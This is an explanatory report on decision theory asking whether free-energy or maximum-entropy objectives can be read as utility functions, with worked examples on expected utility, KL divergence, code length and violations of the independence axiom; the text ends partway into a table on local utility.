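# Can a free-energy or maximum-entropy objective be read as a utility function?

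## What do utility, entropy and free energy mean?

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome of a choice, with higher numbers for outcomes the chooser prefers. Expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern axiomatized in 1944, holds that a rational agent facing risk picks the option with the highest average utility. Entropy and free energy come from physics. Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads over its possibilities, and free energy combines an average energy with an entropy. Statisticians, economists and neuroscientists have since borrowed both, and some of their formulas resemble those of expected utility theory. A theorist adds an entropy to the average of some quantity and assumes that an agent maximizes the sum. Several authors call that sum a utility. Whether the word fits depends on what it means and where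 the entropy comes from.

Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, trace how the vocabulary of free energy spread from physics to other fields. The uses in different fields share mainly the form of the formula. Hermann von Helmholtz's free energy, F = E − TS, is the part of a system's energy E that remains usable for work after subtracting the temperature T times the entropy S. In 1995 Dayan, Hinton, Neal and Zemel used the idea in a neural network, the Helmholtz machine, with log-likelihoods in place of energies. Economists such as McKelvey and Palfrey used similar expressions to model people who choose somewhat at random, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston later built a general theory of the brain on one of them.

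### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes that somebody can choose, as one chooses a ticket. A ticket that pays $100 with probability 0.5, $200 with probability 0.2 and $300 with probability 0.3 is a lottery, and so is $200 for certain. Expected utility is the average of a fixed function U over the outcomes, with the probabilities as weights. For a lottery q it is

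E_q[U] = Σ q(x) U(x),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. U stays the same whichever lottery is on offer. Levin (2006), in *Choice under Uncertainty*, treats linearity in the probabilities as the defining property: a function that scores lotteries is an expected utility exactly when the score of any mixture of two lotteries is the same mixture of their scores.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out when preferences between lotteries have this form. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* proves the result for finitely many outcomes. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries, and its preferences must not form a cycle. Preferences must also be continuous, meaning that if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is as good as M. Finally, preferences must satisfy the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two lotteries with the same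 third lottery in the same proportion never changes which of the two the agent prefers. For example, if a coin toss yields N on tails and the agent's choice of L or M on heads, the agent should choose as it would without the coin. Preferences meet all these conditions if and only if there is some U whose average ranks every lottery as the agent does.

Levin points out that the independence axiom has no counterpart in the ordinary theory of consumption. Someone who prefers two cokes to two Twinkies need not prefer two cokes and a Twinkie to one coke and two Twinkies. The goods in a bundle are consumed together, so each can make the others more or less appealing, whereas only one outcome of a lottery happens.

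People nevertheless violate the axiom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No U fits both preferences, because the first requires 0.10 U($5m) + 0.01 U($0) to exceed 0.11 U($1m) and the second requires the reverse. This is the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais.

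The proof of the theorem also shows how to measure U. The best outcome is assigned the value 1 and the worst the value 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability t at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for sure and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability t and the worst otherwise. Since the values 1 and 0 are arbitrary, preferences fix U only up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

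Other transformations alter the preferences. Suppose the worst outcome has utility 0, the best has utility 1, and a middling one has utility 0.49. A gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst has expected utility 0.6, so it is preferred to the middling outcome. Taking the square root of every utility raises the middling outcome to 0.7 but leaves the gamble at 0.6, so the preference between them reverses even though the outcomes keep the same order.

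Textbooks use the name "von Neumann-Morgenstern utility" for different functions. MIT OpenCourseWare uses it for the function on outcomes, while Levin uses it for the function on lotteries and calls the function on outcomes the Bernoulli utility. Throughout this report, U is the function on outcomes. Complete, transitive and continuous preferences over lotteries guarantee a function that ranks the lotteries, and any increasing transformation of that function gives the same ranking. Representing the preferences by the expected value of a U also requires the independence axiom.

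### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Entropy belongs to a whole distribution. For a distribution q it is

H(q) = −Σ q(x) log q(x),

with natural logarithms, so that the unit is the nat. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Cross-entropy, −Σ q(x) log p(x), is the average of −log p(x) when the outcomes follow q. Subtracting the entropy of q from it leaves the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence,

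KL(q, p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)),

which is never negative and is zero only when q and p are equal.

If a distribution q gives outcomes A and B probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, its entropy is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609, or 0.500 nats. If p gives each outcome probability 0.5, then −log p(x) is 0.693 for both outcomes. The cross-entropy of q relative to p is therefore 0.693, and KL(q, p) is 0.693 − 0.500, or 0.193. KL depends on the order of the two distributions. If the outcomes follow p and we average −log q(x) instead, the cross-entropy is 0.916, the entropy of p is 0.693, and KL(p, q) is 0.223.

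An expected utility averages numbers that don't depend on how probable the outcomes are, whereas entropy averages −log q(x), which depends on the probability of x. If the probability of A rises from 0.8 to 0.9, −log q(A) falls from 0.223 to 0.105, although A itself hasn't changed.

### Adding entropy to expected utility

Theories that combine the two maximise an entropy-regularised objective,

J(q) = E_q[U] + H(q)/β.

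The inverse temperature β is a positive number that sets how heavily utility weighs against entropy. A large β means nearly pure utility maximisation.

To find the best q one can use Lagrange multipliers, a method for maximising a function under a side condition. The condition here is that the probabilities sum to 1. Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, carries out the same steps for a physical system with a given average energy. Take

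Σ q(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ q(x) log q(x) − λ(Σ q(x) − 1),

differentiate with respect to the probability of a single outcome x, and set the result to zero:

U(x) − (1/β)(log q(x) + 1) − λ = 0.

Solving for q(x) gives exp(βU(x)) times a factor that is the same for every outcome. That factor has to make the probabilities sum to 1, so the optimum is

p*(x) = exp(βU(x))/Z, with Z = Σ exp(βU(x)).

This is the Boltzmann distribution. Adding a constant to U doesn't change it, because the constant cancels when we divide by Z. Doubling U does change it unless β is also halved, so a value of β has no meaning until the scale of U is fixed.

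Taking the logarithm of p* and rearranging gives U(x) = (log p*(x) + log Z)/β. Put this into J, collect terms, and the result is

J(q) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(q, p*).

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so p* is the unique maximizer of J. Since Z does not depend on q, J also ranks lotteries by how close they are to p*, as measured by KL divergence.

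In the example of A and B, suppose U(A) = 1, U(B) = 0 and β = log 4, about 1.386. The exponentials are then 4 and 1, so Z is 5 and p* gives A a probability of 0.8. The score of p* is 0.8 + 0.500/1.386, or 1.161. A fair coin scores 0.5 + 0.693/1.386, or 1. A for certain also scores 1, because its utility is 1 and its entropy is 0. Each falls short of the best score by 0.161, which is its divergence from p*, 0.223, divided by β. Under J, an even chance of A therefore scores the same as A for certain, and an 80% chance scores higher than both. Expected utility ranks A for certain first, at 1, followed by the 80% chance at 0.8 and the even chance at 0.5.

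Many authors start instead from a baseline p0, the distribution that the agent would follow without deliberating, and subtract a cost for departing from it. The objective in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) has this form:

E_q[U] − (1/β) KL(q, p0).

The optimum becomes p*(x) = p0(x) exp(βU(x))/Z, where Z is now the sum of p0(x) exp(βU(x)) over x. The identity with KL(q, p*) still holds. If p0 is uniform, the objective differs from J only by a constant.

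Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, show how the agent's choice depends on β. As β goes to infinity the agent always takes the best outcome, as β goes to zero it follows p0, and as β goes to minus infinity it always takes the worst outcome. The maximum of the objective, (1/β) log Z, falls correspondingly from the highest utility to the average under p0 to the lowest utility. Ortega and Braun interpret this maximum as a certainty equivalent, meaning the guaranteed utility that the agent values as much as the whole choice situation, including its costs.

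Sign conventions differ across this literature. Here, J is always a quantity to maximise and F a quantity to minimise, while q is the distribution being chosen, p0 the baseline and p* the optimum. *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010) calls J the "free utility" and uses "free energy" for minus J, in which the energy of an outcome is minus its utility. *Systems of bounded rational agents* uses "free energy" for the quantity that the agent maximises. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) identifies the utility in Bayesian inference with the negative log-likelihood, but an agent that maximises needs the log-likelihood itself.

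### Two kinds of free energy

Gottwald and Braun argue that the name "free energy" covers two ideas with different origins. One, which they call free energy from constraints, starts with a quantity that matters for independent reasons, and with a limit. For example, an agent wants high utility but can process only so much information, or a physicist knows the average energy of a gas and looks for the least committal distribution that agrees with it (maximum-entropy inference, a rule for belief). *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) presents these as two directions of one problem, since one can fix the average and maximise entropy or fix the entropy and maximise the average. Suppose the agent choosing between A and B cannot push the entropy of its choice below 0.500 nats. Its best option is to choose A with probability 0.8, and the calculation gives β = log 4 as the multiplier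 for that limit.

Variational free energy begins with a positive function φ, and nobody need care whether φ is high or low. It is

F(q, φ) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/φ(x)) = E_q[−log φ] − H(q),

and it measures how badly q fits the shape of φ. The q that minimises it is φ divided by its own sum, and the minimum is minus the logarithm of that sum.

The main use is in Bayesian inference. Gottwald and Braun give the example of a farmer who infers the quality of the soil from the crop. Suppose good and poor soil are equally likely beforehand, and that a good harvest has probability 0.6 on good soil and 0.15 on poor. After a good harvest, φ is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for good soil and 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 for poor. The farmer could divide each by their sum, 0.375, to get posterior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Minimising F gives the same result: F is 1.204 for an even split and falls to its minimum, 0.981, at 0.8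 and 0.2. Division is simpler when there are only two hypotheses, but with millions the sum may be too hard to compute. A statistician can then minimise F within a convenient family of distributions, and so get as close to the true posterior as that family allows. Active inference, Friston's account of action, extends the same technique from belief to behaviour.

Substituting φ(x) = exp(βU(x)) turns F(q, φ) into −βJ(q), so whatever minimises F maximises J. The farmer's problem is then mathematically the same as the choice between A and B. In the farmer's problem, log(0.3/0.075) = log 4, which equals β times the difference in utility between A and B, and good soil corresponds to the outcome with the higher utility. But the inference doesn't make good soil desirable. A buyer who hoped for poor soil, to bargain down the price of the field, would compute the same posterior.

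Gottwald and Braun argue that the two ideas remain distinct after the substitution. One can always invent an energy and a multiplier that reproduce a given positive φ, but this does not explain why those quantities should exist. When there is a real constraint, it explains both why β is present and what value it has. In the variational case, there is no limit on entropy and no trade-off involving it. F is one of many error measures with the same minimum, comparable to the squared error between two numbers.

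The dispute is about explanation, not algebra. Gottwald and Braun grant that Bayes' rule minimises a free energy from constraints if log-likelihoods serve as the utilities, and that the contrast weakens once "utility" means little more than a log-probability. The distinction is therefore as strong as the independent evidence for U. Finding that behaviour follows exp(βU) is a discovery if a payoff, a designer's specification or a record of other choices fixes U beforehand, but it only restates the observed distribution in different notation if U is just the logarithm of that distribution.

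*Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) writes variational free energy as an energy minus an entropy and, by analogy with Helmholtz free energy in physics, connects the entropy term with the minimal metabolic cost of neural tissue. The connection may hold, but establishing it requires a physical premise beyond the formula, because the uncertainty of a belief and the amount of fuel a cell burns are different quantities.

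### What could it mean to call J a utility?

Someone who calls J a utility may mean that it is an expected utility. This means that there is a fixed function on outcomes, possibly different from the U inside J, whose average ranks lotteries as J does. One can settle this mathematically by checking whether J's ranking satisfies the independence axiom.

The claim may also be that J is a sensible criterion for choosing between lotteries, whether or not it is an expected utility. Other criteria are taken seriously without being expected utilities. Allais proposed adding a term for the lottery's spread and skewness to expected utility. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, agents may give more weight to worse outcomes. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* points to variational preferences in economics, which combine expected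 utility with an index of ambiguity. J could be another such criterion, but its defenders would then need to give a reason for caring about entropy.

A third claim is that a system whose behaviour fits the formula has preferences. Gottwald and Braun observe that both kinds of model apply to any input-output system, including a person, a cell and a particle in a physical potential. The particle's position at equilibrium follows a Boltzmann distribution, with minus its energy in the place of U, but hardly anyone would infer that the particle wants to be where its energy is lowest. The inference is contested even for people. Some philosophers think a utility function represents something real, such as strength of desire, and others think it is a convenient summary of preferences. In a 2011 paper, Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg deny that theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's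 can characterise an agent's utilities at all. On their view, a person could satisfy every axiom and the resulting U might still not represent what that person values.

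## Is an expected log-probability an expected utility?

The simplest score built from log-probabilities has no entropy term. Take a distribution p that gives every outcome a positive probability, and score each lottery q by

E_q[log p] = Σ q(x) log p(x).

The expected log-probability E_q[log p(x)] is minus the cross-entropy of q relative to p. It is linear in q because log p(x) does not depend on the lottery q, so it is an expected utility in the strict sense, with U(x) = log p(x).

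The result holds only while p stays fixed. If q replaced p, the score would be minus the entropy of q, which is not an average of fixed numbers. If p(x) = 0 for some outcome x, the utility of x is minus infinity, and so is the score of every lottery with any chance of x. This violates continuity, because no mixture of x with a good outcome is exactly as good as an outcome ranked between them.

### From a utility to a probability

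For the reverse direction, johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, starts from a utility function U and looks for a distribution p whose logarithm represents the same preferences. Suppose for now that there are finitely many outcomes. Since preferences leave the scale and zero point of U open, one may multiply U by any positive number α and add any constant c. The numbers exp(αU(x) + c) are always positive, and they sum to 1 if c = −log Σ exp(αU(x)). This gives

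p(x) = exp(αU(x)) / Σ exp(αU(y)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes y, and

E_q[log p] = αE_q[U] + c.

The score of every lottery is its expected utility, rescaled and shifted by constants, so the ranking is the same. The formula for p is again the Boltzmann distribution, with α in place of β. An agent that maximises J chooses the Boltzmann distribution as its lottery, but here p is only used to score lotteries, and an agent free to choose any lottery takes the best outcome for certain.

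Every positive α gives a different p. In the earlier example with outcomes A and B, where U(A) = 1 and U(B) = 0, setting α = log 4 makes p(A) = 0.8. The score is then −0.223 when A is certain, −0.500 for an 80% chance of A and −0.916 for an even chance. Setting α = log 9 makes p(A) = 0.9, and the scores are −0.105, −0.545 and −1.204. The order and relative distances are the same in both cases, with the 80% chance three-fifths of the way from the even chance to certainty, so no choice between lotteries could reveal which p the agent "has".

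### The order of the two distributions

In an online discussion of Friston's work, one participant claimed that maximising the expected log-probability under p proportional to exp(U) is the same as maximising expected utility. Another objected with an example that has two states, with U = 0.001 in state 0 and U = 0 in state 1. One action leads to state 0 with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.5, so the first has the higher expected utility. But p gives state 0 a probability of 0.50025, which is closer to the second action's 0.5. Which action ranks higher depends on how one compares p with the lottery q that each action produces.

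| Score | 99% action | 50% action | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E_q[U] | 0.00099 | 0.00050 | 99% action |
| E_q[log p] | −0.69266 | −0.69315 | 99% action |
| E_p[log q] | −2.31 | −0.69 | 50% action |
| −KL(q, p) | −0.64 | about 0 | 50% action |

The claim is correct for E_q[log p]. The objector used E_p[log q], in which outcomes follow p and the logarithm is of q. He knew that E_q[log p] would favour the 99% action, but replied that inference does not normally use it. Someone fitting a model to data holds fixed the distribution the data follow and varies the one inside the logarithm. An agent choosing an action does the opposite, since the action changes which outcomes occur but not their value.

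E_p[log q] scores q as a forecast. State 1 occurs almost half the time under p, and a forecast that gave it only a 1% chance loses 4.6 nats each time state 1 occurs. That penalty is sensible for a bad forecast, but the 99% action causes state 0 to happen 99% of the time rather than predicting that it will.

The last row adds the entropy of q to E_q[log p], and for a given p it ranks lotteries exactly as J does when β = α. The 50% action has 0.637 nats more entropy, which outweighs its 0.00049 disadvantage in expected utility. Unlike expected utility, this score violates the independence axiom, and its ranking can change when U is multiplied by a positive constant. The 99% action ranks higher if U is multiplied by anything above about 1,300. For E_p[log q] the threshold is about 1,745, while E_q[log p] ranks the 99% action higher at every positive scale.

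The participant who had made the original claim conceded that predicting behaviour requires a temperature as well as preferences, to distinguish wanting something a little from wanting it a lot. He also agreed that his formulation favoured actions that generate a lot of entropy. He suggested instead giving each sequence of actions a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected utility, though he admitted that this was less elegant. In the example, that rule selects the 99% action with a probability of 50.01%. The agent still chooses almost at random, but an unpredictable result no longer makes an action more likely to be chosen.

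Temperature adds something that expected utility theory lacks. In that theory, U and 1,000U represent the same preferences, so the overall scale of a utility function has no meaning, and an agent can't be said to care "a little" or "a lot" on the basis of it. Temperature describes how reliably the agent acts on its preferences, and determining it would require evidence about the agent's choices.

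### Utility as code length

In information theory, −log p(x) is a code length. An efficient code uses short strings for common messages and long strings for rare ones. Morse code, for example, uses a single dot for E and four signals for Q. The best code for outcomes that follow p uses −log p(x) bits for outcome x, with logarithms to base 2. If the outcomes actually follow q, the average length is the cross-entropy of q relative to p.

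Maximising expected utility is therefore equivalent to minimising the average description length of the outcome in a code designed for p. The example in johnswentworth's post is building a house. In a code designed for a world that probably contains a house, a finished house has a short description and a pile of lumber has a long one. The builder shortens the description by turning the lumber into a house. Here p describes the direction in which the builder pushes the world, and need not be anyone's belief about it, while q describes what happens as an observer sees it.

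Measuring utilities in bits does not give them an absolute size, a supposed advantage of this interpretation, because code lengths depend on α and any positive α represents the same preferences. A commenter called localdeity imagined 2^100 possible states, of which someone likes three-quarters, with utility 1, and dislikes the rest, with utility 0. Getting everything this person wants narrows the world from 100 bits to 99.58, which hardly looks like compression. In reply, johnswentworth welcomed the small number as a sign that the preferences are easy to satisfy. But the 0.42-bit difference measures the share of states the person likes, which can be calculated without the code. If all states are equally likely at first, moving the world into the liked states raises expected utility by 0.25 and shortens the average description by 0.25α nats, which can be any positive amount.

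### Entropy plus divergence

The average code length splits into two parts:

E_q[−log p] = H(q) + KL(q, p).

The post reverses the two distributions in the KL term, as Leon Lang pointed out in a review below it. For outcomes A and B, with p(A) = 0.8, the parts are as follows.

| Lottery | H(q) | KL(q, p) | Average code length in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 0 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 80% chance of A | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
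| Even chance | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.916 |
| B for certain | 0 | 1.609 | 1.609 |

An agent that minimises the total tries both to make the outcome more predictable and to bring q closer to p, and these aims can conflict. The 80% chance of A is the lottery closest to p, but A for certain has a shorter code. One commenter objected that an agent with a free choice always goes to zero entropy, so the two terms never balance. johnswentworth replied that the KL term still determines which outcome the agent makes certain, and the first and last rows confirm this.

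The post nevertheless describes expected utility maximisation as making the world look as much like p as possible. This is accurate when all available lotteries have the same entropy, because H(q) is then constant and the lottery with the shortest average code is also the closest to p. For other cases, the post adds variables until every option has the same entropy.

Suppose an agent can toss a coin that gives 1 or 6, or roll a die that gives any number from 1 to 6. The agent wants a 6 and is indifferent among the other numbers. Let p give 6 a probability of 0.5 and each other number 0.1. The coin is the better choice because it gives a 6 half the time, and its average code length is 1.498 nats, against 2.034 for the die. But KL(q, p) is 0.805 for the coin and only 0.243 for the die, because the die spreads its results more widely. An agent that minimized KL(q, p) would therefore roll the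 die.

Now suppose that the toss and the roll both always happen, and the agent chooses only which of them sets the number that matters. A full description of the world then includes the unused result, so its entropy is log 2 + log 6, or 2.485 nats, whichever the agent chooses. Edouard Harris, a commenter who worked out the construction in detail, extends p by making it uniform over the added component. If that component has six possible values, the KL divergence of the whole description is 0.805 for the coin and 1.341 for the die. The coin is now the better choice, by exactly the difference in average code length.

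The die's figure has risen by log 3, or 1.099, because the unused coin takes only two of the six values over which the extended p spreads its probability. This increase exactly offsets the advantage that the die's randomness had given it in the KL divergence. The algebra is right, and the same step works for any finite problem with a suitable extra variable. But the agent has the same options as before, and the same control over the entropy of the number it cares about. We have chosen a description in which the entropy term cancels. So the step shows that expected utility can be written as a divergence, but it gives no reason to think that an agent who wants a 6 wants its results to follow p.

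### Ortega and Braun's conversion theorem

The construction so far takes U as given and finds a p to represent it. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, go further. They start with the probabilities of what a system does and argue that these determine its rewards. They ask for a reward r(x|y) for each event x given another event y, under three conditions:

- Rewards are real numbers.
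- Rewards add up. The reward of coffee and a croissant is the reward of the coffee plus the reward of the croissant given that one has had the coffee.
- More probable events have higher rewards. The probability of x given u exceeds that of y given v exactly when r(x|u) exceeds r(y|v).

They prove that the only rewards meeting these conditions are r(x|y) = k log P(x|y), where k is a positive constant that sets the unit.

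The proof begins with the third condition, which implies that equally probable events have equal rewards. The reward is therefore an increasing function g of the probability alone. If n events follow one another, each with probability p given those before it, their joint probability is p^n. Since rewards add up, g(p^n) = n g(p), which holds when g is a logarithm. For example, an event with probability 1/8 must have three times the reward of an event with probability 1/2.

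To cover probabilities that are not whole powers of each other, take any p and q strictly between 0 and 1 and any positive whole number n. There is a whole number m for which p^n lies between q^(m+1) and q^m. Because g preserves order, g(p^n), which equals n g(p), lies between (m+1)g(q) and m g(q). Both log p / log q and g(p)/g(q) therefore lie between m/n and (m+1)/n, so they differ by at most 1/n. Since this holds for every n, the two ratios are equal, and g is a constant times the logarithm.

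The second condition produces the logarithm, but only the third links probability to desire. Ortega and Braun motivate the third condition by suggesting that some histories of a system may be more probable because the system finds them more desirable, which they call a teleological interpretation in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*. The condition is a premise of the theorem, and it has clear counterexamples.

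One comes from Ortega and Braun's own paper, which simulates matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. In the simulation, both players learn to play at random and to expect random play from each other. All four combinations then have probability 1/4, so each has a reward of log(1/4), or −1.386, for both players. By this measure, neither player cares who wins, although the rules that govern their play have each of them trying to win.

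The condition also gives odd results for combined events. "Coffee or a broken leg" is more probable than "coffee" if a broken leg is possible, so it must have a higher reward. In expected utility theory, an uncertain prospect is never better than its best possible outcome. A log-probability can serve as a utility for single outcomes, but it does not extend to groups of outcomes as an expected utility does.

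*Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) restricts the idea to a decision-maker who can freely choose the probabilities of its actions. This is more plausible, since people tend to choose what they like. But the paper also has an axiom for an adversary, which gives more probable events lower utilities and makes the constant negative. An event with probability 0.8 is therefore more desirable than its alternative under one axiom and less desirable under the other. The theorist has to know whether the system is an adversary before inferring what it wants from the probabilities.

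Even for a cooperative chooser, the theorem does not establish a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. Suppose someone picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If we rescale the log-probabilities so that A gets 1 and C gets 0, B gets 0.356. If this were the person's utility for B, they would be indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 35.6% chance of A and C otherwise. They may be, but we would have to offer them that choice to find out, because the theorem's three conditions concern the probabilities of events, not preferences between lotteries.

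The meaning of an average reward also changes when the system's probabilities change. For a process that follows its own distribution, the expected reward is E_P[log P], or minus its entropy. Two processes with different distributions then have different utility functions, so comparing their averages doesn't rank two lotteries by one set of preferences. In another example in the 2009 paper, an agent tries to predict a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. If the agent expects heads half the time, its average reward is −0.693. Once it has learned the bias, the average is −0.325. The coin still lands heads as often as before, but the agent's forecast has improved, and its reward function has changed with the forecast.

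### Infinitely many outcomes

Ortega and Braun also claim that any desirabilities on a countable set become rewards after a positive rescaling and a shift, provided they have an upper bound. For finite sets this is the construction of p from U, but the claim is false for infinite sets. Suppose every whole number is an outcome with utility 0. The utilities are bounded above by 0, but each term exp(αU(x)) is 1, so the sum is infinite and no shift makes the probabilities add up to 1. The published proof divides by this sum without checking that it is finite. Their later paper on the utility-information equivalence avoids the problem by assuming that all probability spaces are finite.

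The correct condition is that Σ exp(αU(x)) be finite. Over the positive whole numbers, U(n) = −n satisfies it for every positive α, but U(n) = −log n satisfies it only when α is greater than 1, so p exists only for those values. A utility function with a lower bound never satisfies the condition on an infinite set, because every term in the sum is at least some fixed positive number. This excludes all bounded utility functions on infinite sets, which are otherwise the easiest for expected utility theory to handle because their averages are always finite.

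Daniel Kokotajlo raised a related problem, utilities with no upper bound, in the comments on johnswentworth's post. Code lengths cannot fall below zero, so an agent that minimises them has a best possible state. But someone who values pleasure minus pain, or the number of paperclips, may think a better state is always possible. Rohin Shah replied that a world with room for more paperclips takes more bits to describe before anyone optimises it, so optimising it can shorten the description by more. A world that can hold only 10 paperclips might go from 100 bits to 1, and a world that can hold 10^100 might go from 10^101 bits to 1.

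Shah's answer works for each finite world, with a different p for each. Kokotajlo's objection was about a single p that covers every number of paperclips, and he is right about that case. Probabilities that sum to 1 always have a maximum, so log p always has a best outcome.

In his reply, johnswentworth accepted that no ordinary distribution exists in such cases and proposed leaving p unnormalised. He imagined a series of worlds in which the number of paperclips X must stay below a limit n. In each world the code length for X is log Z_n − αX, where Z_n is the sum that normalises the distribution. As n grows, log Z_n goes to infinity, but it is the same for every X, so one can drop it and record only how many more or fewer bits one outcome needs than another. Information theorists treat continuous quantities in a similar way, since an exact real number would take infinitely many bits.

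This preserves the comparisons required for expected utility. The relative length of an outcome is −αU(x), and lotteries with finite expected utilities keep their order. But −αU(x) is the original utility with its sign and scale changed, and unlike a real code length, it can be negative. Matching the world to p also fails. If the outcomes are the whole numbers and all have the same utility, the lottery closest to the unnormalised p would be a uniform distribution over infinitely many outcomes, which doesn't exist.

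## Does adding an entropy term break expected utility theory?

E_q[log p] is an expected utility because the number attached to each outcome stays fixed while the lottery varies. J lacks this property. Written as a single average, it is

J(q) = Σ q(x) [U(x) − log q(x)/β],

and the number in brackets changes with the probability of x. Let β = 1, U(A) = 0.1 and U(B) = 0. Then A for certain scores 0.1 and B for certain scores 0, so a score that was linear in the probabilities would give an even chance of the two 0.05. J gives it 0.05 + 0.693, or 0.743.

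With two or more outcomes and a finite β, no fixed utility function U′, even one very different from U, has an average that ranks all lotteries as J does. If one did, at least one sure outcome would be among the best lotteries, because an average never exceeds the largest of the numbers that go into it. But J has a single best lottery, the Boltzmann distribution, which gives every outcome a positive probability, so no sure outcome is best. The nonlinearity of J isn't enough to prove this, since exp(E_q[U]) is also nonlinear and ranks lotteries exactly as E_q[U] does.

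### Where independence fails

J must therefore violate the independence axiom. Under J, A for certain scores 0.1 and B for certain scores 0, so the agent prefers A. If a fair coin instead determines the outcome, the agent gets A on heads and whichever of the two it picked on tails. Picking A still gives A for certain and scores 0.1, but picking B gives an even chance of each and scores 0.743, so the preference reverses. It reverses even if the coin lands heads only 2% of the time, because a 2% chance of A and a 98% chance of B scores slightly more than A for certain.

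A larger β shrinks the effect without removing it. At β = 100 the even chance scores only 0.057, but a lottery with a 1 in 100,000 chance of B still scores higher than A for certain. The slope of entropy is infinite at probability zero, so a small enough probability of a bad outcome always adds more through entropy than it takes away in expected utility.

The reversal depends on A appearing on both sides of the coin. If the third lottery s has no outcome in common with q, then

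J(λq + (1−λ)s) = λJ(q) + (1−λ)J(s) + h(λ)/β,

where h(λ) is the entropy of the coin. That last term is the same for any q, so mixing with s can't change which of two such lotteries ranks higher. If heads yields some other outcome C, picking A still beats picking B, by 0.05.

Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, build a theory on this kind of restricted independence. Their main axiom, branch cancellation, applies when two lotteries give the same prize with the same probability. If that prize differs from all the others in both lotteries, replacing it with another prize in both doesn't affect the ranking. With some continuity and dominance conditions, this axiom implies that people value a lottery over money at its expected utility minus a term, such as entropy, that depends only on the probabilities. A stronger axiom, which J also satisfies, allows whole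 shared sublotteries to be replaced and makes the term a sum over outcomes, as entropy is. Dong and Mononen cite an experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck in which 82% of subjects wanted their choices to follow the stronger axiom.

### Dominance and the sign of the entropy term

J violates stochastic dominance as well as independence. A defender of J might accept the violation of independence, since the Allais paradox shows that reasonable people violate it too, but stochastic dominance is a more basic requirement. One lottery dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of doing that well or better, and for some outcome a higher chance. Getting A for certain dominates an even chance of A or B, yet J ranks the even chance higher.

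*The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* (Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker, 2004) argues that any "utility of gambling", meaning a value or disvalue of risk itself, almost unavoidably violates either dominance or transitivity. The paper's own model scores sure and risky outcomes with different functions and contains no entropy, but the dilemma also applies to J. Because J gives every lottery a single number, it is transitive, so it violates dominance instead. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote in 1944 that a specific utility of gambling "cannot be formulated free of contradiction on this level", and Diecidue and colleagues speculate that the two had foreseen such a violation.

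An entropy term can help to describe how people choose, but J has the wrong sign for it. Luce, Ng and colleagues (2008), in *Utility of gambling II*, derive a weighted utility plus an entropy term from axioms and find that it accommodates the Allais paradox. To see what sign this requires when the first term is ordinary expected utility, let

D = 0.11 U($1m) − 0.10 U($5m) − 0.01 U($0).

Without entropy, choosing the certain million requires a positive D, and choosing the 10% chance of $5 million over the 11% chance of $1 million requires a negative D. The certain million has no entropy, and its risky alternative has 0.380 nats. The 11% chance of $1 million has about 0.02 nats more than the 10% chance of $5 million. Under J, these two common choices therefore require D to be both above 0.380/β and below −0.02/β, which is impossible. If each nat of entropy instead lowers the objective by γ,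 both choices are consistent with any D between −0.380γ and 0.02γ.

An experiment by Bernheim and Sprenger, which Dong and Mononen discuss, also suggests that added entropy can make a gamble less attractive. Subjects valued a gamble with a 40% chance of $30 and a 60% chance of $20. The experimenters then split the $20 prize into a 30% chance of $19.50 and a 30% chance of $20.50. The sure amount that subjects considered as good as the gamble fell by an average of $0.47, and Dong and Mononen calculate that expected utility accounts for less than one cent of this. The split adds 0.416 nats of entropy, so under J the sure amount should have risen. When the experimenters listed the 60% chance as two 30% chances of the same $20, valuations hardly changed, which suggests that subjects disliked the extra distinct prize rather than the longer description.

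### Local utility

Even without independence, much of the machinery of expected utility theory still works. Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, showed that its basic tools and results require only that preferences vary smoothly with the probabilities. The idea comes from calculus, where a smooth curve looks straight from close up. If q changes slightly to r, J changes by approximately

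Σ (r(x) − q(x)) u_q(x), with u_q(x) = U(x) − (log q(x) + 1)/β.

The function u_q is the derivative of J with respect to the probability of x. Economists call it the local utility function at q, because an agent with J as its objective judges small changes to q as if it were maximising the expected value of u_q. The local utility depends on q, as A and B show when β = 1.

| Probability of A | Local utility of A | Local utility of B |
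|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.207 | −0.307 |
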